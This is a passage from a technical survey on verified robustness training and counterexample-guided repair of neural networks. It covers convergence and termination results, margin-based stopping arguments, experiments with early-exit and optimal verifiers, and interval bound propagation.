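where the sum runs over the K − 1 wrong classes. The sum is at least its largest term and at most K − 1 times that term. This gives an inequality that Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, state:

v(x′) ≤ s(x′) ≤ v(x′) + ln(K − 1).

The cross-entropy is ln(1 + eˢ), which increases with s at a slope below 1. Let x_v be the input with the largest violation and x_c the input with the largest cross-entropy. Then

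s(x_c) ≤ v(x_c) + ln(K − 1) ≤ v(x_v) + ln(K − 1) ≤ s(x_v) + ln(K − 1).

So the cross-entropy at x_v is within ln(K − 1) of the maximum. This bound on δ is about 2.20 for ten classes. It is zero for two classes, because s and v are then the same function.

The bound is tighter when the loss is small. For u ≥ 0, 1 + (K − 1)u is at most (1 + u)^(K−1), so the maximum cross-entropy is also at most K − 1 times the cross-entropy at x_v. If training lowers the loss at x_v to 0.01, the maximum loss for ten classes is at most 0.09.

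Robey and colleagues give a small example in which cross-entropy and the violation have different maximizers. A linear classifier assigns the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ to three classes. The training point is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attack may move the point by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is largest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classification is still correct. The violation is largest at about (0.57, −0.43), where the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier chooses the third class. The cross-entropy is 0.97 at the first input and 0.92 at the second. The counterexample is therefore only 0.05 below the maximum cross-entropy, while the bound allows a gap of ln 2, or 0.69.

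By the same reasoning in reverse, the inequality also limits how badly a cross-entropy attack can fail, because the violation at x_c is within ln(K − 1) of the worst violation. With ten classes, an exact cross-entropy attack therefore finds a counterexample whenever the worst violation exceeds 2.20. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats Robey and colleagues' argument that the maximum of the training loss can be arbitrarily large even when the attack has found no misclassification. For cross-entropy, this requires the number of classes to grow without limit, because a correctly classified input has a loss of at most ln K.

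For Jin and colleagues' theorem, however, a δ of 2.20 is very large. With ρ = 10, the floor on the squared gradient norm is 4ρδ = 88. A δ of 0.0001 would lower it to 0.004. There are two ways to remove the mismatch:

- Training can minimize a function of the violation, such as ln(1 + eᵛ). An optimal verifier then maximizes the training loss itself. Ding and colleagues found that the gradient of v was unstable in practice, because it jumps when a different wrong class takes the lead, and they used cross-entropy instead. Jin and colleagues' theorem tolerates these jumps if the attacker's choice includes the wrong class as well as the input, since the loss for each fixed choice is still smooth when the network is smooth.
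- The verifier can maximize cross-entropy directly. Li and colleagues recommend adding a nonlinear objective to the network as an extra output, and their verifier supports the exponentials and logarithms that cross-entropy needs. The exact solvers that Strong and colleagues used accept only linear objectives, so they would have to approximate cross-entropy with additional ReLU layers.

### Repair as constrained optimization

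Counterexample-guided repair uses the verifier's output differently. Boetius and colleagues write it as a robust optimization problem, meaning one whose constraints must hold for every value of an uncertain quantity. Here that quantity is the input:

minimize J(θ) subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

X is the property's input set, and f(θ, x) is the satisfaction function applied to the network's output on x. J measures how well the network does its original task and could be the ordinary training loss or the distance from the original parameters.

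These constraints rule out a counterexample at any training point, whereas an average loss can allow one if that lowers the losses at other points. There are infinitely many constraints, so each round of the repair loop enforces only those at the counterexamples on its list. The verification step minimizes f over X, which is the inner maximization with the sign reversed.

Boetius and colleagues prove that this loop stops for linear models and single neurons if the verifier is optimal. In Proposition 4.5, they show that an early-exit verifier removes the guarantee, even for a model with a single parameter. The model outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and the property requires the output to be non-negative, so θ must be at least 1. J is |θ|, so repair sets θ to the smallest value that satisfies the constraints on its list.

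Starting from θ = 0, every x above 0 is a counterexample. Suppose the verifier returns x = 1/6. The smallest parameter that corrects this input is θ = 1/6. The verifier next returns 1/4, then 3/10, and in round N

x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

Each of these inputs is a genuine counterexample for the current θ, and each repair moves θ just far enough to correct it. The loop never stops, and θ approaches 1/2. In round 10 the verifier returns a violation of about 0.008, although the worst violation is 0.59. An optimal verifier would have returned x = 1 in the first round, and repair would have finished with θ = 1.

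This sequence is a worst case, and a real verifier need not produce it. If the verifier picked a counterexample uniformly at random from those that remain, the expected distance from θ to 1 would halve each round. θ would then converge to the right value but, with probability 1, never reach it, so the loop still would not stop.

### Minimal corrections and fixed steps

The following comparison is an original calculation, not a result from Boetius and colleagues. It keeps the model and the early-exit verifier but replaces exact repair with gradient steps on the violation, x − θ. The gradient in θ is −1 at every x, so with η = 0.1 each round raises θ by 0.1, whichever counterexample the verifier returns. A counterexample exists as long as θ is below 1, so training reaches θ = 1 in ten rounds and then stops.

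The failure in Proposition 4.5 comes from combining weak counterexamples with minimal corrections. A weak counterexample needs only a small correction, and if the corrections shrink fast enough, their sum stays below the distance θ has to move. In the proposition, the corrections are 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1/2.

Gradient steps can fail in the same way if they shrink with the violation. The squared violation (x − θ)² has the gradient −2(x − θ), so a step with η = 0.5 moves θ to x, and training on this loss would reproduce the sequence in the proposition. Cross-entropy does not have this problem. Ding and colleagues show that its gradient is the gradient of s multiplied by the total probability of the wrong classes, which is at least one half at any counterexample. If θ − x is the margin of a two-class classifier, each step with η = 0.1 raises θ by at least 0.05, and training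 takes at most 20 rounds.

Exact repair can also avoid the failure by requiring slightly more than the property does. For most repairs in their experiments, Boetius and colleagues set a satisfaction constant of 0.0001, the minimum value the satisfaction function must reach at every listed counterexample. In the one-parameter example, each correction would then exceed 0.0001, so the loop would stop within 10,000 rounds.

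The example is unusually favourable to gradient steps because every counterexample gives the same gradient. In a network, a step that corrects one counterexample can make another worse, as the ties between maximizers showed. The Perceptron bound of Charles and colleagues addresses this problem for linear classifiers. Its proof requires only that the current classifier misclassifies the input used in each update and that the best classifier gets it right with a margin of at least γ − r. Any counterexample on separable data meets both conditions, so the same bound on the number of updates holds with an early-exit verifier.

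### Which theorems a verifier satisfies

An optimal verifier meets the attack requirement in most of the convergence theorems if it maximizes the function the theorem uses, but the theorems' other assumptions may still fail. Exact solvers work on ReLU networks, which have no finite ρ, so Jin and colleagues' theorem does not apply to them even when δ is nearly zero. Li and colleagues' verifier also handles smooth activations such as tanh. A smooth network whose weights stay bounded, trained with a measured δ, would satisfy all the assumptions of Jin and colleagues' theorem.

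A verifier also cannot remove the problem of ties and near-ties in Danskin's theorem, because even a solver tolerance of 0.0001 can produce the wrong gradient.

Mianjy and Arora's factor of two is easier to achieve. In a two-class problem, the probability of the wrong class is at least one half at any counterexample, so the worst case is at most twice as high.

The table compares only the requirements on the attack. For the verifiers, it assumes that the search finishes and that the counterexamples are genuine.

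| Result | Requirement on the attack | PGD | Early-exit verifier | Optimal verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danskin's theorem, single maximizer | Exact maximizer | No guarantee | Not met | Met only up to solver tolerance |
| Wang and colleagues | FOSC value at most c | Checkable at each step | No guarantee | Met if the loss is smooth |
| Sinha and colleagues | Within δ of the penalized maximum | Met if γ exceeds L_x | No guarantee | Met if the objective includes the penalty |
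| Jin and colleagues | Within δ of the maximum | δ unknown | δ up to the maximum loss minus 0.69 | Met for a margin loss; δ up to ln(K − 1) for cross-entropy |
| Fiez and colleagues | Output changes smoothly with θ | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Gao and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Any allowed input | Met | Met | Met |
| Gradient steps on linear classifiers | Exact maximizer | Met for a box, with enough steps | Not met | Met |
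| Perceptron of Charles and colleagues | Any counterexample, if one exists | Met for a box, with enough steps | Met | Met |
| Mianjy and Arora | At least about half the worst-case probability | Met, by their proof | Met when a counterexample exists | Met |
| Repair of linear models and single neurons, Boetius and colleagues | Largest violation | No guarantee | Not met | Met |

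## When a training loop with a complete verifier must stop

A training loop with a complete verifier stops only when no counterexample remains. Most convergence theorems guarantee only a near-stationary point, which can have a high robust loss, or a loss below some positive ε. Counterexamples may remain even when the average loss is low, because a barely violated property may add almost nothing to it.

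### Adding a margin

Suppose a specification has n properties, and let fᵢ(θ, x) be the satisfaction function of property i, which is negative exactly when x is a counterexample to that property. If the loss for each property is the size of the violation, max(0, −fᵢ), a violation of 0.0001 adds only 0.0001/n to the average loss. Smaller violations add even less, so no positive threshold ε on the average loss rules out every violation.

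The remedy is to require each property to hold by a margin τ > 0, using the hinge loss

max(0, τ − fᵢ(θ, x)).

Every counterexample now has a loss above τ, however small its violation. So, as with the ln 2 threshold for cross-entropy in the first section, no counterexample remains once the average worst-case loss is below τ/n. With n = 100 and τ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.005, and a theorem can guarantee that the loss falls below it after finitely many rounds.

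With a complete verifier, the same threshold works for the training-attack loss L_A. If a property fails, the verifier returns a counterexample whose loss exceeds τ, wherever it lies. So if L_A is below τ/n, no counterexample exists, even if the verifier exits early and δ is large. This argument needs the margin. In the example where repair with an early-exit verifier never stops, the violation the verifier returns shrinks towards zero while the worst violation stays above 0.5.

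Requiring a margin makes the training problem harder, because some network within reach must satisfy the properties by that margin. Rescaling the network does not help, because multiplying its output by ten multiplies both the achievable margin and the length of the gradients by ten, which leaves the number of rounds in the regret bound unchanged.

### A stopping guarantee for very wide networks

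Zhang and colleagues bound L_A for any attack, so their theorem for very wide networks can be combined with this argument. The result below is an inference from their theorem, and they do not state it themselves.

Let the labels be +1 and −1 and the loss be |f(x) − y|, which meets the theorem's conditions. A counterexample is an allowed input where the output is zero or has the wrong sign. The output is then at least 1 away from the label, so the loss is at least 1. Each round goes as follows:

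1. The verifier searches the allowed set of every training point.
2. If it finds no counterexample, the loop stops.
3. Otherwise, each counterexample replaces its training point, the other points stay as they are, and the parameters take one gradient step on the average loss over all n inputs.

While the loop runs, at least one input has a loss of 1 or more, so L_A is at least 1/n. By the theorem, with high probability over the random start, L_A falls to ε or below in one of the first T rounds. If ε is set just under 1/n, then with the same probability the loop must stop within T rounds. T is of order R²/ε², or about R²n², where R measures how far the weights may move.

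An early-exit verifier is enough because every counterexample has a loss of at least 1, and it can stop searching for the round after its first counterexample. The theorem averages over all n points, so the clean points must stay in the loss. The proof also seems to allow training on the counterexample alone, because the robust network it constructs has a low loss at every allowed input, not just on average. The loss in each round would then be at least 1 instead of 1/n, so an accuracy such as 1/3 would be enough and the factor n² would disappear.

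For n = 100, the theorem as stated gives a bound of order 10,000R² rounds. The regret argument requires a network width of order 10⁴⁸ even for R = 1, and the proof that a robust network exists requires a width above 10⁸²⁰. With that proof's estimate of R, the bound on rounds exceeds 10⁵⁰⁰. By comparison, the largest network that Boetius and colleagues repaired has 880 ReLU units.

The guarantee has other limits:

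- It covers only local robustness with two classes, around training points more than 2r apart.
- The allowed sets in the theorem are patches of a sphere, whereas verifiers usually search boxes. A counterexample from a surrounding box could lie outside the allowed set, where the theorem does not apply.
- Each round takes one gradient step on fresh inputs. The theorem does not cover a loop that retrains to convergence between calls to the verifier.

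Because of the last limit, the result does not contradict the example of endless repair. In that example, the corrections shrink as the violations shrink. The absolute loss, by contrast, has the same slope at a barely misclassified input as at a badly misclassified one, so weak counterexamples do not shorten the gradient steps.

### Verification as a stopping rule

Zhang and colleagues guarantee a low L_A only in the best of T rounds. With PGD, that may be a round in which the attack failed. With a complete verifier, the loop can stop as soon as the verifier finds no counterexample and keep the current parameters. It doesn't need to know T in advance, and the theorem gives T only up to unspecified constants.

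The final verification is valid whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold. A network of ordinary width may also reach the same stopping point, and its robustness around the training points is then just as certain, but there is no guarantee before training that the loop will stop.

### Repair loops that keep every counterexample

Boetius and colleagues show that if a repair loop stops, its result is optimal (Proposition 4.1). The final parameters are the best that satisfy the listed constraints, and the verifier has shown that they satisfy all the others too. The gradient loop has no such guarantee.

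Whether repair stops depends on the model and the input set. The table gives Boetius and colleagues' results, which are for an optimal verifier except where noted.

| Problem | Examples | Must the loop stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction function linear in the input; input set a closed, bounded polytope | Linear regression, linear support vector machines, deep linear networks | Yes (Theorem 4.3) |
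| Satisfaction function continuous and monotone in each input coordinate; input set a box | Linear classifiers, single ReLU neurons | Yes, if the verifier prefers corners (Theorem 4.4) |
| Unbounded input set | Neural networks | No (Proposition 4.2) |
| Bounded input set | Neural networks | Left open |
| Early-exit verifier | Even a one-parameter linear model | No (Proposition 4.5) |

The proof of Theorem 4.3 relies on a polytope having finitely many corners. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, so the verifier returns corners. Once a corner is on the list of counterexamples, all later parameters satisfy the property there. If the verifier returns that corner again, the property holds even in the worst case and the loop stops. This must happen eventually because the corners are finite in number, although for a box that number doubles with each input coordinate.

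Theorem 4.4 uses the same count. One can move each coordinate of a worst input in turn to an edge of the box without raising the satisfaction function, so some corner of the box is also a worst input.

With an unbounded input set, the counterexamples can run off to infinity. In a simplified version of the example behind Proposition 4.2, the property is

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real x,

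and repair minimizes max(0, −θ). Only θ ≤ −1 satisfies the property, but every θ ≥ 0 has the lowest possible cost, so the loop can start at θ = 0. The verifier returns some x at or above θ, where the left side is zero. The cheapest correction raises θ to at least x + 1, and the verifier then returns a larger x. θ moves ever farther from the solution. The violation is 1 in every round, so a margin would not help.

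### Bounded input sets

Neither argument settles the case of a neural network with a bounded input set. Counting corners does not work because the worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move when the parameters change. The argument that relies on counterexamples growing without limit does not apply either, because the set is bounded. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) still describes termination as not guaranteed in general, citing Boetius and colleagues.

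A small network shows that the loop can run forever in this case too, even with an optimal verifier. The example is an original calculation, not a published result. The network has two ReLU units and computes

2 · max(0, θ − x) + ½ · max(0, x) − ½

for x between 0 and 1. The property requires a non-negative output, and θ starts at 0. For θ between 0 and 1, the output falls until x = θ and then rises, so the worst input is x = θ, with output −(1 − θ)/2. The smallest increase in θ that corrects this input covers a quarter of the distance from θ to 1. So θ goes from 0 to 1/4, then to 7/16, and so on. It approaches 1, where the property holds, but never reaches it.

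Repair may change all the parameters, so the example also needs a performance measure that favours changing θ. The total absolute change from the original parameters works if every parameter except θ is counted ten times. Changing the other parameters could reduce the change needed in θ, but their total change would have to be more than a tenth of that reduction, so changing θ alone always gives the smallest weighted total. This answers the general question, but only for a performance measure chosen for the purpose. Whether the loop can run forever with an ordinary training loss remains open.

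### Stopping within a tolerance

The example converges, as older theory predicts. The repair loop is a case of a method that Blankenship and Falk analyzed in *Infinitely constrained optimization problems* (1976) for continuous functions on compact sets, without assuming convexity. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) gives a version of their theorem. If the parameters that satisfy the initial constraints form a compact set, the method either stops at an optimum or produces a sequence whose accumulation points are all optimal.

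A loop that accepts small violations must stop after finitely many rounds. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, prove this for any tolerance v > 0 by showing that the parameters from different rounds cannot be close together. Suppose that in some round the worst violation, at input x, is still above v. In every later round the parameters satisfy the property at x, so the satisfaction function there has risen by more than v. If it changes by at most G times the change in θ, the parameters have moved by more than v/G. Balls of radius v/(2G) around the parameters of different rounds therefore do not overlap. If all p parameters stay within a ball of radius B, the number of rounds is at most

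(2BG/v + 1)ᵖ.

The published bound omits the factor of 2. The proof does not need convexity, which only makes the re-solving step tractable. It applies to ReLU networks if the parameters and inputs stay bounded. With B = G = 1, a tolerance of v = 0.0001 and ten parameters, the bound is about 10⁴³ rounds. Mutapcic and Boyd say that actual runs take vastly fewer, and their design for an array of 40 antennas met this tolerance in 20 rounds. In the two-unit network above, the worst violation falls below 0.0001 after 30 corrections.

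Adding a margin gives a stronger result, again by inference. If each repair must raise the satisfaction function to at least τ at every listed input, even a counterexample with a tiny violation forces the parameters to move by more than τ/G, so the same bound holds with τ in place of v. The loop ends either with no counterexample or with the finding that no parameters in the ball meet the listed constraints. An early-exit verifier is enough here too. With τ = 0.0001, the two-unit network satisfies the property completely after 30 corrections.

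*Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) uses similar slack in control theory. Each counterexample rules out a ball of candidate control inputs. Finitely many balls may not cover every bad candidate near the boundary, so the method also rejects some good candidates that lack a margin.

Changing how the loop picks its next candidate can also make it stop. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) searches for a function that proves a controlled system stable. It guarantees that the loop stops by picking a central point among the remaining candidates instead of making the smallest correction. *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (Tsoukalas, 2011) sets a target for the performance measure. Under mild assumptions, the modified method needs only finitely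 many rounds to either find parameters that satisfy every constraint and meet the target or prove that none exist.

### Finite-precision weights

Computers store each weight with finitely many bits, so a network has finitely many possible weight settings, which in principle also forces a loop to stop. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) includes the result that counterexample-guided program synthesis terminates whenever the set of candidate programs is finite. Each counterexample rules out at least the current candidate, so the loop needs neither a margin nor an optimal verifier. But 1,000 32-bit weights have about 10⁹⁶³³ possible settings, so the resulting bound has no practical use.

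The argument also requires the re-solving step to search directly over the stored values. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) observes that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round them. It treats searching over continuous weights and searching over stored values as different problems, with different upper bounds on complexity, and recommends that each tool state which one it solves. A network that satisfied its specification before rounding may violate it afterwards, so the verifier has to check the rounded weights.

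### Fresh and stored counterexamples

Gradient training can also store counterexamples by adding them to the training set, but this changes the objective. The robust loss φ takes the maximum over each allowed set, while the loss on a stored list is a mean, so a new counterexample counts less as the list grows. In a list of 10,000 inputs, one with a loss of 1 contributes only 0.0001 to the mean.

Averaging the loss over a growing list of inputs breaks the stopping argument for wide networks. If the loop adds one counterexample per round, the list holds n + t inputs in round t, and the newest counterexample guarantees only that the average loss is at least 1/(n + t). Averaged over T rounds, this lower bound is about ln(1 + T/n)/T, which shrinks faster than the 1/√T term in the regret bound. The two bounds therefore never conflict, so the argument no longer shows that the loop must stop. Training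 on the worst stored input for each training point restores the argument, because these inputs are all allowed and at least one of them still has a loss of 1 or more.

Storing inputs can still make training more stable. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks with planted counterexamples to test whether verifiers wrongly certify them. Training had difficulty converging when it used only fresh perturbations, because fitting a new perturbation often undid the progress on earlier ones. Keeping the perturbations from the most recent epochs reduced the problem.

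Such a window also limits the dilution. With w stored inputs per training point, one counterexample still guarantees an average loss of 1/(wn). The stopping argument for wide networks therefore works, but the bound on the number of rounds grows by a factor of at least w².

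## Experiments with verifiers in the loop, and training on verified bounds

In theory, repair with an early-exit verifier may never stop. To test whether this happens in practice, Boetius and colleagues repaired small networks with their modified ERAN verifier in both early-exit and optimal modes.

### Weak and worst-case counterexamples in repair

The comparison covered 234 repair cases:

- 50 cases used a classifier of handwritten digits with 880 ReLU units. Each required robustness at radius 0.03 around 25 training images where the network was not yet robust.
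- 34 cases used ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have 300 ReLU units each. When the other aircraft is distant and slow, "clear of conflict" must never be the network's least recommended advice.
- 100 cases used a network with 20 ReLU units that predicts whether two particles will collide. Each required robustness at radius 0.05 around ten training inputs.
- 50 cases used networks with 32 ReLU units that direct database lookups to the right block of an index. The prediction had to be within one block of the correct one.

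Each verifier call returned a single counterexample, so the comparison measures the quality of counterexamples, not their number. The time limit was three hours per case for the digit and aircraft networks and one hour for the others.

The optimal verifier more often needed fewer rounds than the early-exit verifier, except on the database networks, where both needed the same number. But each of the optimal verifier's searches took longer, and the early-exit verifier finished sooner in most cases on the digit and aircraft networks. On the two smaller kinds of network, total times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

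Boetius and colleagues also tried starting each repair with a PGD-type falsifier, run from ten random points, and switching to the early-exit verifier once the falsifier found no more counterexamples. The table shows the share of cases that ended with a verified network.

| Networks | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier | PGD, then early-exit verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96% | 100% | 100% |
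| Aircraft | 82% | 100% | PGD found almost no counterexamples |
| Particles | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Database index | 92% | 92% | 94% |

On the digit and aircraft networks, the optimal verifier's failures were timeouts. On the smaller networks, retraining sometimes could not remove all the counterexamples. No failed case took unusually many rounds with either verifier. The choice of verifier made little difference to the repaired networks, whose median accuracy on digits was 97.4% with the optimal verifier and 97.5% with the early-exit one.

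On digits, PGD was about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier and sometimes found larger violations. Repair that began with PGD was fastest in 70% of the digit cases, and repair with the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%. The optimal verifier was never the fastest. PGD did not help on the aircraft networks, although all 34 violated the property. On those networks, another falsifier, which searches the whole input set, was about ten times faster than the verifier. However, it sometimes led to more rounds or made the last verifier calls slower, so total time improved by less.

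These results suggest that repair rarely needs worst-case counterexamples in practice, although the termination proofs require them. The endless loop in the earlier example needs both an unlucky sequence of counterexamples and minimal corrections, but most of these repairs enforced a small margin. Worst-case counterexamples mainly reduce the number of rounds, which is worthwhile only if retraining is slow compared with verification. The evidence comes from very small networks and does not rule out endless repair on other problems.

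Worst-case counterexamples do help when they take little computation to find. Boetius and colleagues also repaired 100 linear regression models from the database index, which predict a key's position. The worst violation of each property lies at one of the two ends of an interval, so checking both ends replaces the verifier. Repair then becomes a single quadratic program, with no loop. With this method, 72% of the models met an error limit of 100 positions. With the repair method used on the networks, limited here to two rounds, 58% did. The quadratic program finds a solution whenever one exists, so the remaining 28% could not have met the limit with the small safety margin the method requires.

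### Enumerating unsafe regions

Control engineers use similar loops to train networks that serve as safety certificates. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network V that marks a system state as safe when V is zero or negative. The certificate is valid if every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and is followed by a marked state. A counterexample is a marked state that fails either condition.

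The standard method searches for counterexamples with PGD and calls a complete verifier when PGD finds none. PGD searches locally, so it may miss violations elsewhere and trigger a slow verification too early. Clement and colleagues instead label random states as violating or not and fit an ensemble of decision trees to the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the method keeps boxes that together cover a chosen share of the violating volume with high confidence. It then samples states from these boxes, discards any that are not counterexamples, and trains on the rest. A complete verifier still makes the final check.

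The table compares the two methods on five simulated systems, with results averaged over three random seeds. "Certified" is the percentage of truly safe states that the final certificate marks as safe.

| System | Certified, PGD | Certified, enumeration | Verifier calls, PGD | Verifier calls, enumeration | Seconds, PGD | Seconds, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9 | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 219 | 108 |
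| Unicycle | 94.3 | 94.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Racing car | none | 61.6 | – | 6.3 | timeout | 1,729 |
| Cart and pole | 45.9 | 45.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0 | 69.9 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 7,955 | 1,732 |

Enumeration produced verified certificates for all five systems, while PGD produced none for the racing car. The stated time limit was 150 minutes (9,000 seconds), but the PGD times for the robot arm have a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds, which is impossible for three runs that each finished within that limit. The limit may therefore apply to something other than total time, which makes the racing car's timeout harder to interpret.

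On the pendulum, enumeration took 1,563 training iterations on average and PGD took 2,014. With twice as many units per layer, the averages were 496 and 965. Clement and colleagues also compared enumeration with uniform random sampling, which is a cleaner comparison than the one with PGD because only the source of the counterexamples differs. On the robot arm, random sampling produced no certificate in 5,000 iterations, whereas enumeration needed 2,129.

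The boxes fit some problems poorly. On the cart and pole, the violating region has curved edges, so many sampled states are uninformative. Enumeration still saved time there but certified a slightly smaller region.

### A counterexample from every region

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a more exact enumeration to train Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is zero at a system's resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory, so finding one proves that the system settles there. *Hyperlyve* represents the function as a ReLU network, lists all the regions on which the network is affine, and checks them in parallel.

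An affine function is lowest at a corner of each region, so evaluating the corners finds the worst violation of positivity exactly. For the decrease condition, the verifier returns the first violation it finds in a region, and a local optimizer moves this counterexample to a nearby worst case before training uses it. The optimizer may not find the global maximum, so δ remains unknown for this condition.

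On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, a standard test problem with three variables, Hyperlyve and two general-purpose verifiers each found a first counterexample in about two seconds. The other two verifiers stopped there, while Hyperlyve went on to find 221 counterexamples in 11.8 seconds in total. On a late candidate for a two-joint robot arm, only one region still had a violation. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds, the verifier α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and the other verifier reached the one-hour limit.

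Yarbrough and colleagues report training times for converged runs but not the number of rounds. They mark incomplete convergence only for a competing tool, FOSSIL, which failed in one of five runs on epidemic models with six and seven variables, so all runs of their own tool, Hyperlyve, seem to have ended with verified certificates. Hyperlyve took 77 seconds on the epidemic model with ten variables, while FOSSIL timed out on the one with eight. They argue that using more than one counterexample per round improves training, but they did not test this by training with only one.

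Using many counterexamples can help with descent, because lowering a maximum requires lowering the loss at every maximizer. But a step on their average loss may still fail to lower the maximum. In the earlier example with φ = θ₁ + 3|θ₂|, the two maximizers at θ₂ = 0 have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3), and a step against their equal average lowers φ. If three quarters of the counterexamples have gradient (1, 3), the average is (1, 1.5), and a step of size η against it raises φ by 3.5η. The step lowers φ only if each gradient's share is between 4/9 and 5/9. Danskin's Descent Direction chooses suitable weights, whereas a plain average depends on how many counterexamples come from each region. Returning counterexamples from every region makes it less likely that a maximizer is missing, but does not guarantee suitable weights.

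When training starts from a poor network, counterexamples can also accumulate faster than training can remove them, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They therefore first train a controller and Lyapunov function that mostly work, then begin the counterexample loop.

### Interval bound propagation

Training can also avoid the search for counterexamples by minimizing a verified upper bound on the worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes such a bound by replacing each value the network computes with an interval guaranteed to contain it.

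If a layer computes Wx + b and each input lies within ρ of a centre c, the output interval has centre Wc + b and half-width |W|ρ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

As an example, let the input be (1, 0.5) with r = 0.1, so x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Two ReLU units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

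and the margin of the correct class is h₁ − h₂ − 0.7. IBP goes as follows:

1. The inputs to the units have centres 1.5 and 0.5. Both have half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.
2. So h₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Neither interval contains negative numbers, so ReLU changes nothing.
3. The lowest possible margin, according to the intervals, is 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.1.

The network is in fact robust here. Both units are active on the whole box, so h₁ − h₂ equals 2x₂, and the lowest margin is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. IBP combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.9, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.1, but no single input attains both. The worst-case logistic loss is 0.64, and the IBP bound on it is 0.74.

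The verifier α,β-CROWN reduces this error by keeping bounds as affine functions of the input for longer. In the example, it can carry forward 2x₂ − 0.7 and then minimize it over the box. To find the minimum, it uses the lower end of an input's interval if its coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative, which gives exactly 0.1. Li and colleagues note in their tutorial on the verifier that these bounds are also differentiable, so training can use them.

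Training on the IBP bound uses backpropagation to compute the bound's gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose the margin is h₁ − v·h₂ − 0.7, where the weight v starts at 1. Its lower bound is 0.6 − 0.7v, and the logistic loss of this bound has gradient 0.37 with respect to v at v = 1. One gradient step with η = 0.5 reduces v to 0.82 and raises the lower bound to 0.03. The bound is now positive, which proves that no allowed input changes the classification.

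### What verified bounds change

Let U(θ) be the average verified bound over the training points. Then

L_A(θ) ≤ φ(θ) ≤ U(θ).

Adversarial training minimizes the left side, which does not limit how large φ can be. A low U guarantees a low φ, whichever attack an opponent uses. With logistic loss, a U below the earlier threshold of 0.69/n rules out counterexamples around any of the n training points.

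U is also an ordinary function of θ, with no inner maximization to approximate, so training on it needs neither Danskin's theorem nor a bound on δ. IBP tracks a centre and a half-width, so it takes roughly twice the computation of evaluating the network once, which is far less than PGD needs.

However, minimizing U is a different problem from minimizing φ, and a stationary point of U need not be a stationary point of φ. If a network is robust but has loose bounds, as in the example, training changes its weights only to tighten the bounds, which can reduce performance on the original task. After training, a complete verifier can still prove robustness where the training bounds were too loose to do so.

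### A convergence theorem for interval bounds

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes IBP training of a two-layer ReLU network with logistic loss and random initial weights. It proves that if the network is wide enough and the perturbation radius is small enough, gradient descent converges with high probability, at a linear rate, to zero robust training error.

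Like the theorems of Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, this result requires a very wide network, but it covers every attack, not just the one used in training. However, it holds only when the radius is small.

A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why width alone is not enough. Take the network with one hidden layer of m neurons from the section on overparameterized networks, with standard normal weights and 784 inputs. Each input image has length 1. For m = 10,000 and r = 0.001:

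- The output before training is typically about 0.7 in size.
- The best attack can lower it by about 0.44.
- IBP allows for a fall of about 31.

IBP overestimates the fall by a factor of √(m/2), or 71 here, because it bounds each neuron using its own worst-case input. The factor grows with the width of the network.

To close the gap, training would have to shift each neuron's input by about r times the sum of that neuron's absolute weights, which is 0.63. A neuron's input is typically about 1 in size, so this shift would turn many neurons on or off, and the network would no longer be nearly linear in its weights. The shift does not depend on m, and only a smaller radius reduces it. Images of handwritten digits have a Euclidean length of about 9, so r = 0.001 corresponds to changing each pixel by about 0.009. The usual radius for these images is 0.3.

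### Barrier certificates from a zero loss

Recent work on barrier certificates uses tighter sets than intervals. A barrier certificate is a function that is positive on every unsafe state and zero or negative on every starting state. Wherever it is zero, it must decrease along the system's trajectories, so no trajectory can pass from a starting state to an unsafe one.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) turns each requirement for a barrier certificate into a loss on a verified bound. For the unsafe states, the loss is max(0, τ − b), where b is a verified lower bound on the network's output and τ is a small margin. The other losses have the same form. When all the losses sum to zero, every requirement holds and training stops, with no separate verification step.

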